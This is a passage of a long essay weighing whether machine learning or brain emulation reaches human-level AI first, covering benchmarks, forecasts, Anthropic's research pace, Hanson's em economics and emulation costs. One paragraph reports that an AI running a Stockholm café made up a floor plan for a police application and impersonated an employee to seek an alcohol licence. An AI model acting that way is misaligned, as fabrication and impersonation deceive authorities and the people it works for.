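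By July, the best models could often complete software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and the length of task they could complete was doubling about every four months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on much larger software projects whose results are easy to check.

The people who set the human times for these tasks were new to the code, and Wiblin thinks that someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. The task lengths also describe tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. According to a rule of thumb at METR, the organisation that measures these lengths, a model always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. An employer can let the model retry the unreliable third, but still needs people for the tasks it never completes.

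Humans no longer have an advantage on short office tasks, even though office work is where one would most expect it to survive. OpenAI's GDPval test uses well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the human answer about 40% of the time. By mid-2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. These later graders were AI systems, and human judges might be less generous to the model, but less than a year earlier AI graders had also preferred the human work.

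### Whole jobs and open-ended research

Most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks. A shop manager has to notice which problems matter, decide what to do about them and wait months to learn whether the decision was good. Wiblin's evidence on this kind of work is much less flattering to AI:

| Test | What the AI achieved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business | About $10,000 from a start of $500 | Its designers think a good human player would make over $60,000 |
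| A real café in Stockholm | Bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months | Many new cafés run by people also fail |
| A real shop in San Francisco | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months | Most of the money went on the city's high rents |
| AA-Briefcase, a month of office work per task | The best model finished everything in about 3% of tasks | No human figure |

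The café's AI manager hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for outdoor seating. It also made up the floor plan for that application, impersonated an employee of the firm behind the experiment to seek an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. Smith predicted that AI would never have any sort of success at managing a company. This is already some success, though well short of what people expect from a competent manager.

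Research also involves the messy work of deciding what to try next. Wiblin describes a test in which Anthropic compared its researchers' past decisions with what Claude Mythos would have suggested. The model proposed a better direction in 64% of the cases where the researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of those where they thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged which direction was better after seeing how each had turned out.

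AI probably does worse at messy work because of how it is trained. Developers can let a model attempt a coding problem thousands of times and automatically reward the attempts that work, but nobody can easily do that with a year of running a café. Wiblin thinks models are improving at messy work, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but he knows of no measurement that shows whether they are catching up with their performance on clean tasks. Developers have released stronger models since he recorded the episode.

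A system that rarely improves on the good decisions of Anthropic's researchers might still be at human level, because very few people could improve on them either. The café is a better test than the research result, since plenty of ordinary people can keep one supplied with bread, and it is also closer to what emulation promises. A working copy of an experienced café manager might be bad at theoretical physics, but it could run a café, and if its synapses changed as they should, it could learn to run a different one.

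So we can reasonably say that machine learning has reached human level if we count tasks, or that it hasn't if we count jobs. Counting jobs seems better for judging the race, because supporters of emulation were predicting machines that could take over people's work. A machine that needs a person to define each task and check the result can't yet do that. Machine learning also clearly hasn't met the stricter test in the question Hanson answered, which covers *every* intellectual domain.

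### The claim that the race is over

Mikhail Belkin co-wrote the paper with Chen arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. In his essay *Lena, or the road not taken*, he treats the race between machine learning and brain emulation as decided. The title comes from a short story in which companies run millions of copies of one man's scanned brain to write reports, translate and operate vehicles. Belkin observes that AI systems now match or exceed these fictional uploads at many of the same tasks, while the most complex brain fully mapped so far is a fruit fly's.

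He doesn't think this was obvious in advance. He writes that in 2000 engineered intelligence looked several conceptual breakthroughs away, while brain mapping had a long but plausible path from worm to fly, fish, mouse and human. The outlook changed when researchers discovered that intelligence would emerge from data and computation, using "nearly the same methods" they had in 2000 at a far larger scale.

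Belkin also disagrees with Hanson about the value of the mind's evolved detail. Hanson expects a machine that inherits it to have an advantage in the economy. Belkin calls it "legacy code" from the struggle to survive, and thinks using a simulated brain to write software makes no more sense than using a human brain for long division. The comparison works well for calculation but is less convincing for the café, where a large part of the job is knowing what customers will put up with.

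Belkin's evidence shows that machine learning produced useful digital intelligence before emulation did. That is a lower bar than human level, because the fictional uploads do only the handful of jobs their authors thought of. But machine learning could effectively win the race before it reaches human level, if emulation is too far behind to have a realistic chance of catching up. Whether this weaker version of Belkin's claim holds depends on how long machine learning will take to reach human level.

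### When others expect human level

Most forecasters still put human level in the future, but they forecast different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes this milestone from AI that can automate all white-collar work, though he expects the first to lead quickly to the second. Wiblin gives dates for fully automated AI research. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander's threshold is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

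| Source | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | Plausible in 2028, but possibly the mid-2030s |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

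Alexander's threshold is closest to what people usually mean by human level. An automated AI researcher might arrive while AI still loses money running cafés, because AI companies train their models hardest on the skills that AI research needs.

Wiblin gives several reasons the wait could be longer. Current models may lack something important, such as the ability to learn from a few examples. Training on tasks with checkable answers may not improve performance on messy ones. And by 2030 the AI industry may be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer expand by taking chips from other buyers, which would slow the growth of training.

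Some sceptics object to the idea of intelligence behind the forecasts. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu describes intelligence as general-purpose, holistic and typically well adapted to its surroundings. He suspects that AI companies are instead building "distorted intelligence". On this view, a model could beat experts on every benchmark without being at human level. The definition can still be tested, because a system that ran real shops well for years would be hard to call badly adapted.

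Even when a prediction's deadline has almost passed, whether it was right can depend on the definition of AGI. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay's biggest prediction was that there would be no AGI that year. He was right by Alexander's threshold, but Chen and Belkin's would make him wrong even before the year ended.

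### The pace at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

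Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

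In July, Wiblin thought a larger model probably explained a sudden jump in the same index, since the next release seemed to return to the old trend, but he had only two data points after the jump began. METR's estimate covers a longer period and suggests that the faster pace has lasted. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

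METR measured how fast models are improving at clean tasks. Its estimate doesn't show that they have reached human level or that they are improving as fast at messy work, but it suggests a long stall is less likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

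Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts earlier because of METR's findings. Mowshowitz thinks some people are now overreacting, but that many of them should have updated months ago. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated it most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

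Even on Alexander's dates, emulation is unlikely to come first. He gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive after 2045. If no human emulation can arrive before then, emulation has at most a 25% chance of coming first, and only if it is certain to beat any machine learning that arrives after 2045. A reasonable estimate would be much lower, because Schons's late 2040s date for emulation is the optimistic end of a range that runs to the end of the century. Belkin is therefore probably right that the race is practically over, although machine learning hasn't quite reached human level.

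### AI's share of the world's pay

Machine learning is far from human level by the economic tests. Hanson's preferred measure is AI's share of what the world pays for work. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it, or around $60 trillion.

For AI, Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That may be too high, because it assumes that very fast growth continues. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was $47 billion. But $200 billion also leaves out every other developer, so it will do for a rough estimate:

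$$\frac{\$200\text{ billion}}{\$60\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.3\%$$

AI revenue would therefore have to grow about 300-fold to match what human workers earn. If it doubled every year and wages stayed the same, that would take a little over eight years. At the pace of early 2026, when the two companies' combined revenue was growing about eightfold a year, it would take less than three years. That pace is unlikely to last, but Hanson's description of the share as "rising very slowly" is no longer accurate.

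The yardstick also has a serious flaw when AI is cheap. Suppose AI charges a fraction $c$ of the human price for the same work and does a share $w$ of all work. Then

$$\frac{\text{AI pay}}{\text{human pay}} = \frac{cw}{1-w}$$

Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis that put the cost of AI on software tasks at around 3% of the human cost. If that ratio held for all work, AI would have to do about 97% of the world's work before total spending on AI matched total pay to people. Anyone who waited for the two to become equal would therefore recognize AI's arrival only after nearly all of the change had happened.

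Wages for the remaining human work might also rise. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his paper on AI and the economy, Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If AI does most tasks quickly but people still have to do a few slowly, those few limit total output. Jones expects this to delay AI's effects by decades rather than prevent them. If he is right, low income from AI in 2026 is weak evidence of what the models can do.

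### Employment and the 10% trigger

Hanson's bet with Barnett requires US labour force participation to fall below 10%, far below what forecasters expect. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a median forecast for US employment of a 1% rise by 2027, a 0.5% fall by 2030 and a 4% fall by 2035. About 60% of American adults have jobs, so a 4% fall would leave a little under 58% employed. Participation below 10% would require more than five-sixths of the jobs to disappear.

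Forecasters on the same site expect human-level AI around the end of 2030, so they evidently don't expect it to end most employment within five years. Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap, which he defines as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them. He thinks there is a 50% chance it will last less than ten years. Companies have to adopt the technology, regulators may hold it back and people have to reorganise their work around it. The computer scientist Narayanan goes further, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

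Acemoglu expects the effect to stay small for longer. In an essay that Huxiu published in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he estimates that AI will be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He points out that speech recognition software was already 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got little benefit from it for two decades. That delay is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but a weaker reason to doubt what the technology can do.

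These delays give emulation more time to win Hanson's bets, but they don't affect which route reaches human level first.

### Hanson's dates and his ordering

Hanson made two separate predictions in his reply to Return magazine. He put the median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also thought emulation was a bit more likely than language models to come first. The reply is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demonstrations then in the news, which suggests 2022 or early 2023. If so, his thirty years would end in the early 2050s.

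He was cautious because he had misjudged AI progress before. In 1983 he read about impressive new AI programs, concluded that human level must be near and left graduate school in physics to work on AI. He later decided that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far is left to go. The notes to his undated interview with The Cognitive Revolution mention human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, somewhat earlier than 2150. In 2024 he still expected ems to arrive before other *cheap* AGI, though he may have changed his dates since.

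Hanson is right that demonstrations are weak evidence, but much of the evidence since he wrote goes beyond demonstrations. Customers paid little for most of the programs that impressed people in earlier decades, but they now pay AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Models have also gone from attempting tasks in a research field to settling some of its oldest problems.

The 2150 date covers human-level AI by any route, including emulation, so his two predictions fit together in one model. Suppose he wrote in 2023 and gave human-level AI the same chance of arriving every year. A median of 127 years then means that

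$$P(\text{human-level AI within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - 2^{-t/127}$$

This gives a 15% chance within thirty years, which fits "pretty sure" it won't happen, but only about a 4% chance within eight years, by around the end of 2030. If "a bit more likely" means 55% for emulation and 45% for machine learning, the chance of machine learning arriving first and within eight years is just under 2%.

Compare this with a rival forecaster in 2023 who was certain that machine learning would come first, with a median wait of twenty years:

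| When machine learning reaches human level | Hanson's model | Rival's model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 years | 1.9% | 24% | About 13 to 1 for the rival |
| Between 100 and 108 years | 1.1% | 0.8% | About 1.5 to 1 for Hanson |

Machine learning comes first in both rows, contrary to the order Hanson favoured. Yet if it reached human level in the 2120s, that would slightly favour his model over the rival's, because his timing would have been much closer. If it got there early, that would count heavily against him, mostly because of the date, which favours the rival by nearly 6 to 1, while the order alone does so by only about 2 to 1.

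His premises could also still hold if machine learning reached human level first. Suppose it did so in 2125, after a century of separate inventions, and the first emulation followed in 2130, perhaps because one kind of brain scanner took longer than expected. AI software would have advanced slowly, as he said, and the mind would have turned out to need many different tools, each of which took people years to build. Nobody would have much reason to reject his account of intelligence.

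If machine learning reached human level first, by 2030, the result couldn't be explained that way. The premise that AI software advances slowly would be false, and so would the estimate of centuries based on it. The claim that intelligence consists of many separately built tools would also be harder to defend, because developers would have reached human level mostly by scaling up one general training method. Hanson could still say that inheriting human detail is valuable, but not that a machine needs a brain scan to inherit enough of it. Only the premise that emulation needs no theory of intelligence would be unaffected.

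## What remains of the case for emulation if machine learning comes first

Some reasons for working on brain emulation don't require it to arrive first. Hanson argued that people paid too little attention to the emulation scenario, even if it was unlikely. His account of an emulation economy might also apply to other digital workers, and emulations might be useful even if they arrived late. Some people also wanted to deliberately make emulation come first, for safety. If machine learning comes first, Hanson's economics of copying is the strongest remaining part of the case, and the hope that emulations will compete for ordinary jobs is the weakest.

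### How much attention an unlikely scenario deserves

In his 2016 post *Idea Talkers Clump*, Hanson complained that ordinary AI got a hundred times as much attention as emulation. He argued that studying a scenario has diminishing returns because the first people to study it find the easy results, so another hour of work is worth more on a neglected scenario than on a crowded one. Even if emulation were only 1% as likely as ordinary AI, he wrote, much more than 1% of thinkers should study it.

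He withdrew that last step after Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, reminded him of what happens when value grows with the logarithm of effort. Suppose emulation has a probability $p$ of coming first and gets a share $a$ of all the effort, while ordinary AI gets the rest. The expected value is

$$p\log a + (1-p)\log(1-a)$$

This is largest when an extra hour is worth the same on either scenario:

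$$\frac{p}{a} = \frac{1-p}{1-a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = p$$

Effort should therefore be proportional to probability. This result already accounts for diminishing returns, which are the reason to give emulation some effort instead of putting everything into the likelier scenario. They don't justify giving emulation a share of effort larger than its probability.

Logarithmic returns are a plausible assumption for research. Cotton-Barratt argues that they hold roughly in any area with many different problems. His example is drug research, where resources have grown exponentially while the number of new US drugs has grown only linearly. But he expects them not to hold at the very start of a field, and cites a study that, judging by the number of first-rate contributors, found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones.

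The social science of ems is about as young as a field can be. With square-root returns for both scenarios, the best split follows the square of the odds, which is much harsher on the less likely one:

| Chance that emulation comes first | Best share of effort, logarithmic returns | Best share of effort, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 1% |
| 3% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |

Hanson estimated that emulation was getting about 1% of the attention. With logarithmic returns, he was right to complain if he gave emulation a 9% chance, the break-even point of the bet he offered, because it should have received about nine times as much attention. At Eth's 3%, it should have received three times as much, and at Metaculus's 1%, its share was already right. With square-root returns, 1% of the attention was about right even for a 9% chance.

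Sandberg reached a similar result by simulation in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* (2016). With two scenarios, known probabilities and square-root returns, an even split scored about 0.71 on his scale, and favouring the likelier scenario raised this to 0.8, contrary to what he had expected. But when he replaced the probabilities with random guesses, spreading effort evenly did best, because concentrating it on a guess gains nothing. Sandberg sided with Hanson, since forecasters know so little about which scenario will happen. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2016, because there is much more evidence about how fast each route is moving.

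All these calculations treat an hour of study as equally productive in either scenario. Hanson thinks ems are easier to analyse than other AI, because we already know a lot about people. If we learn twice as much from an hour spent studying ems, emulation's share under logarithmic returns should roughly double.

Once machine learning has reached human level, emulation can no longer come first, so that possibility is no longer a reason to study the scenario. Studying it in 2016 may still have been sensible, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

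### Which parts of *The Age of Em* carry over

Hanson was still presenting the em scenario at a Foresight Institute event in 2026. Much of it would be useful without ems, because many of his conclusions depend only on employers being able to copy a worker. Others need the worker to have a human mind. Going by the chapter summaries that Hanson published, the main themes divide roughly like this:

| Theme in the book | What it relies on | Does it apply to trained systems? |
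|---|---|---|
| Wages close to the cost of hardware | Copying and competition | Yes |
| An economy that doubles every few weeks | Factories that can make workers as fast as other equipment | Yes, if it is right at all |
| Training one worker, then copying it many times | Copying | Yes |
| Copies that do one short task and then end | Copying | Yes |
| "Clans" of copies that trust each other more than families do | Copying and human loyalty | Unclear |
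| Retirement after a few centuries of experience | Brains that grow less flexible | Probably not |
| Romance, religion and swearing at work | Human motives | No |
| A long period of high demand for ems | Other AI being less than halfway to human level | No |

Sandberg made a similar distinction in his review of the book. He thought the economic arguments were fairly robust whatever one believes about em society, because an economy that can turn capital almost directly into labour will probably grow very fast, whether the labour comes from ems or AI.

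*What fully automated firms will look like*, a later essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, supports this. Patel imagines companies staffed by descendants of today's language models instead of emulations, and he still ends up with several of Hanson's ideas. A company would train one excellent engineer at great expense and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It would also copy whole teams that had worked well together.

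In Patel's firms, copies of a chief executive report back to a central model, which absorbs what each has learned. Hanson's ems can't do this because nobody understands brains well enough to merge two sets of memories, so each copy keeps its own experience and gradually becomes a different person. A firm that can merge its workers has less need for the clans and reputations that hold Hanson's society together. Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

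The parts of the case that also apply to machine learning still have their weaknesses. Hanson bases his growth rate partly on 3D printers that can make about half their own components in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. This estimate doesn't depend on brains. Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), answered that zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow such growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. If Caplan is right, Hanson's forecast is wrong for trained systems too.

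The wage forecast also depends on competition between suppliers. Hanson expects wages to fall to within a factor of four of the hardware cost once there are about a thousand scanned people competing for jobs and a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds. Trained systems might come from only three or four companies, which could charge far more than their costs. Hanson seems to have seen that ordinary AI required a separate analysis. A grant proposal published by Open Philanthropy describes his plan to work out the social consequences of AI software in a world where no single actor dominates.

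Caplan objected to the human half of the book for a different reason. Hanson says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan thinks they would choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would be wrong. If he is right, machine learning coming first undermines the book less than it seems to, because the em economy would have looked like an AI economy anyway. Caplan's objection probably goes too far, because jobs that involve customers or colleagues reward social skill, and Hanson expects selection to weaken human inclinations, such as those toward art and parenting, without removing whole abilities.

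Hanson came to think that his scenario could survive other AI getting far ahead. He wrote in the book that he expected it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 10% whether they held or not. In a later blog post he raised the overall figure to 80%. Old technologies often last beside new ones when the jobs they do are varied enough, as walking has lasted beside cars. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected ems to find plenty of it whenever they arrived, and he thought the book would still be relevant if they earned only 10% of world income. But walking has lasted because it is cheap, and whether ems could earn that share depends heavily on what they would cost to run.

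### Emulations that arrive late

Human-level machine learning could make emulation arrive much sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, emulation research that would otherwise take twenty years would take two.

A 2026 forum memo on emulation's role in the AI transition reaches a similar figure by listing the steps that intelligence can't speed up. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature enough for experiments. Preparing brain tissue for scanning takes several weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team couldn't go back to record an important molecule it had missed, and would want to succeed with a mouse before trying a human. The memo estimates that all this would take six months if everything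 worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. So if machine learning reached human level first, it might fairly quickly become possible to find out whether emulation is feasible, provided someone still wanted to know.

The author is much less hopeful about what emulations could do once they existed. The problem is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to keep the current state of each one available. An emulation that can learn needs roughly 3.5 million gigabytes for this. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs

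$$\frac{3{,}500{,}000}{80} \approx 44{,}000 \text{ processors}$$

Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the number of processors needed, and the memo's range is 10,000 to 40,000. With 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It could think at most about five times as fast as a person, because all the processors have to finish each step before any can start the next. The work a person does in an hour would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times what the author assumes for a senior professional. The same processors could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. The author concludes that emulations would never compete with purpose-built AI, except at tasks that specifically require a human.

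The author discloses having written the memo with Claude Opus 4.6. The author supplied the ideas and wrote most of the main text, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculations. The arithmetic above is easy to check, but the assumptions behind it are harder to check. For example, the estimate depends on updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. This saves a huge amount of computing, but the published tests of the method cover networks on a single processor, not on thousands. Nobody has tested deleting weak synapses in a realistic brain model either.

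Cheaper computing would help emulations compete with people but not with AI. If the price of computing halved every two years, an emulation would cost the same as a human professional after about 11 to 15 years. But trained AI systems run on the same processors, so they would get cheaper at the same rate.

A better objection is that the first emulations would contain a lot of unnecessary detail. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that $10^{15}$ operations per second would be enough for the brain's intellectual work. About 15 H100s can do that for $30 an hour. If engineers could compress an emulation that far, it would be cheaper than the professional, though they would also have to shrink its memory about a thousandfold. The author expects that a smaller network could learn to imitate an emulation for a few seconds at a time, but doubts that it would stay faithful over months,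 as the person's beliefs and memories changed. An employer might not mind, because a compressed copy that had drifted from its original could still be good at its job, but it would then be hard to justify calling it an emulation.

The comparison also assumes that trained systems can already do everything an emulation can. Machine learning could meet the looser test of human level and still be bad at some kinds of work. Emulations would then have a market, at least for a while, if that work was worth thousands of dollars an hour, though very little work is.

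Cost matters less to people who want a copy of a particular person. Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation would still want one even if a language model were better at tasks such as writing reports. Human-level machine learning might even make emulation more practical by speeding up the research.

### Making emulation come first on purpose

Salamon and Shulman asked whether people could *make* emulation arrive before other AI. A forecast that emulation has a 1% chance doesn't refute a plan to do this, because the forecast is mostly about what will happen if nobody carries out the plan.

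They hoped that emulations of people would have human values, whereas most possible powerful AIs would not. Salamon didn't expect a world of emulations to last, since emulated researchers could design other AI faster than humans can. She saw emulation as a platform for building that AI more carefully. Her main example was an arms race like the one for the nuclear bomb, which the United States built four years before the next country. A project with the same lead and emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have four thousand years of thinking time to spend on safety. It could also test the same emulated person repeatedly from the same starting point and give each copy a narrow, closely watched role.

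The memo's estimates undermine the arithmetic. At five times human speed, an emulation would get only twenty years of thinking time from a four-year lead, and 1% of the world's AI computing power could have run only a few dozen emulations by 2027. Salamon's version works only if computers are plentiful by the time the brain science is ready.

Emulations might also be less trustworthy than the people they came from. A slight error in the rules by which synapses change could act like a drug that never wears off. The copy might seem normal at first and then develop a different personality. Even a perfect copy would live in conditions no human has experienced, with great power and the ability to edit its own mind. Salamon herself warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman and that competition between emulations could erode the values that made them attractive. Emulation also carries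 a moral risk, because a cruel owner could make thousands of copies of someone and hurt them all.

Above all, other AI could reach human level before emulation does, and the spillover problem makes this more likely. So speeding up emulation is unlikely to be enough, and the plan would need a ban or a long pause on other AI. Emulation is probably decades away without AI's help, and a pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years.

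Salamon mentioned a variant that would still work if machine learning reached human level first. Developers would build a partly controlled AI, use it to create emulations, and leave the design of anything more advanced to the emulations. This would need a much shorter pause, perhaps a year or two. But the developers would have to stop just when AI had become extremely valuable, and trust it to copy human brains correctly before they trusted it with much else.

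### Whether to fund it now

The memo's author tries to put a number on what money spent today would do for this variant. Suppose a pause has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, emulations take $T$ months to build, and earlier research shortens this by $\Delta$ months. The research makes a difference only if the pause collapses in the short interval between the new finishing date and the old one. The chance of that is approximately

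$$h\,\Delta\,\exp(-hT)$$

which is largest when $h = 1/T$. If $T$ is 12 months and $100 million of research saves 0.3 months, the chance is at most 0.9%. The author lowers it to 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and gives a 1% chance that there will be such a pause and that emulations would be useful in it. Having them in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives

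$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.000003$$

or three chances in a million for $100 million. The first $10 million would achieve about half of that.

Most of these inputs are guesses. If a pause is ten times as likely, the answer is ten times as large. The 0.3 months is especially uncertain, because the author assumes that later AI will redo nearly everything today's neuroscientists could discover. That assumption is reasonable for software and theory but less convincing for slow physical work, such as preparing tissue or raising and recording animals, where a good collection of data might save more time than the author allows. The author replies that scanning mice could go on alongside the rest of the work and so wouldn't delay the final result.

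The calculation also covers only safety. Koene's case for emulation as a hedge against machine learning stalling is separate, and it holds until machine learning reaches human level. Maps and models of small brains are useful to biology and medicine even if no one ever emulates a person. The field is small enough for modest sums to matter. By the memo's rough estimate, spillover from $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day.

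The best argument against spending much more now is that waiting may delay emulation very little. If machine learning is a few years from human level, researchers will soon have far better tools, and a human emulation project started today would be barely ahead of one started then. If it is decades away, an early start is worth much more. For someone unsure which is true, small-animal work looks reasonable to fund because it would test whether emulation is feasible at all. A multibillion-dollar project to emulate a human before machine learning reaches human level does not look reasonable unless governments first agree to a pause that seems likely to last.
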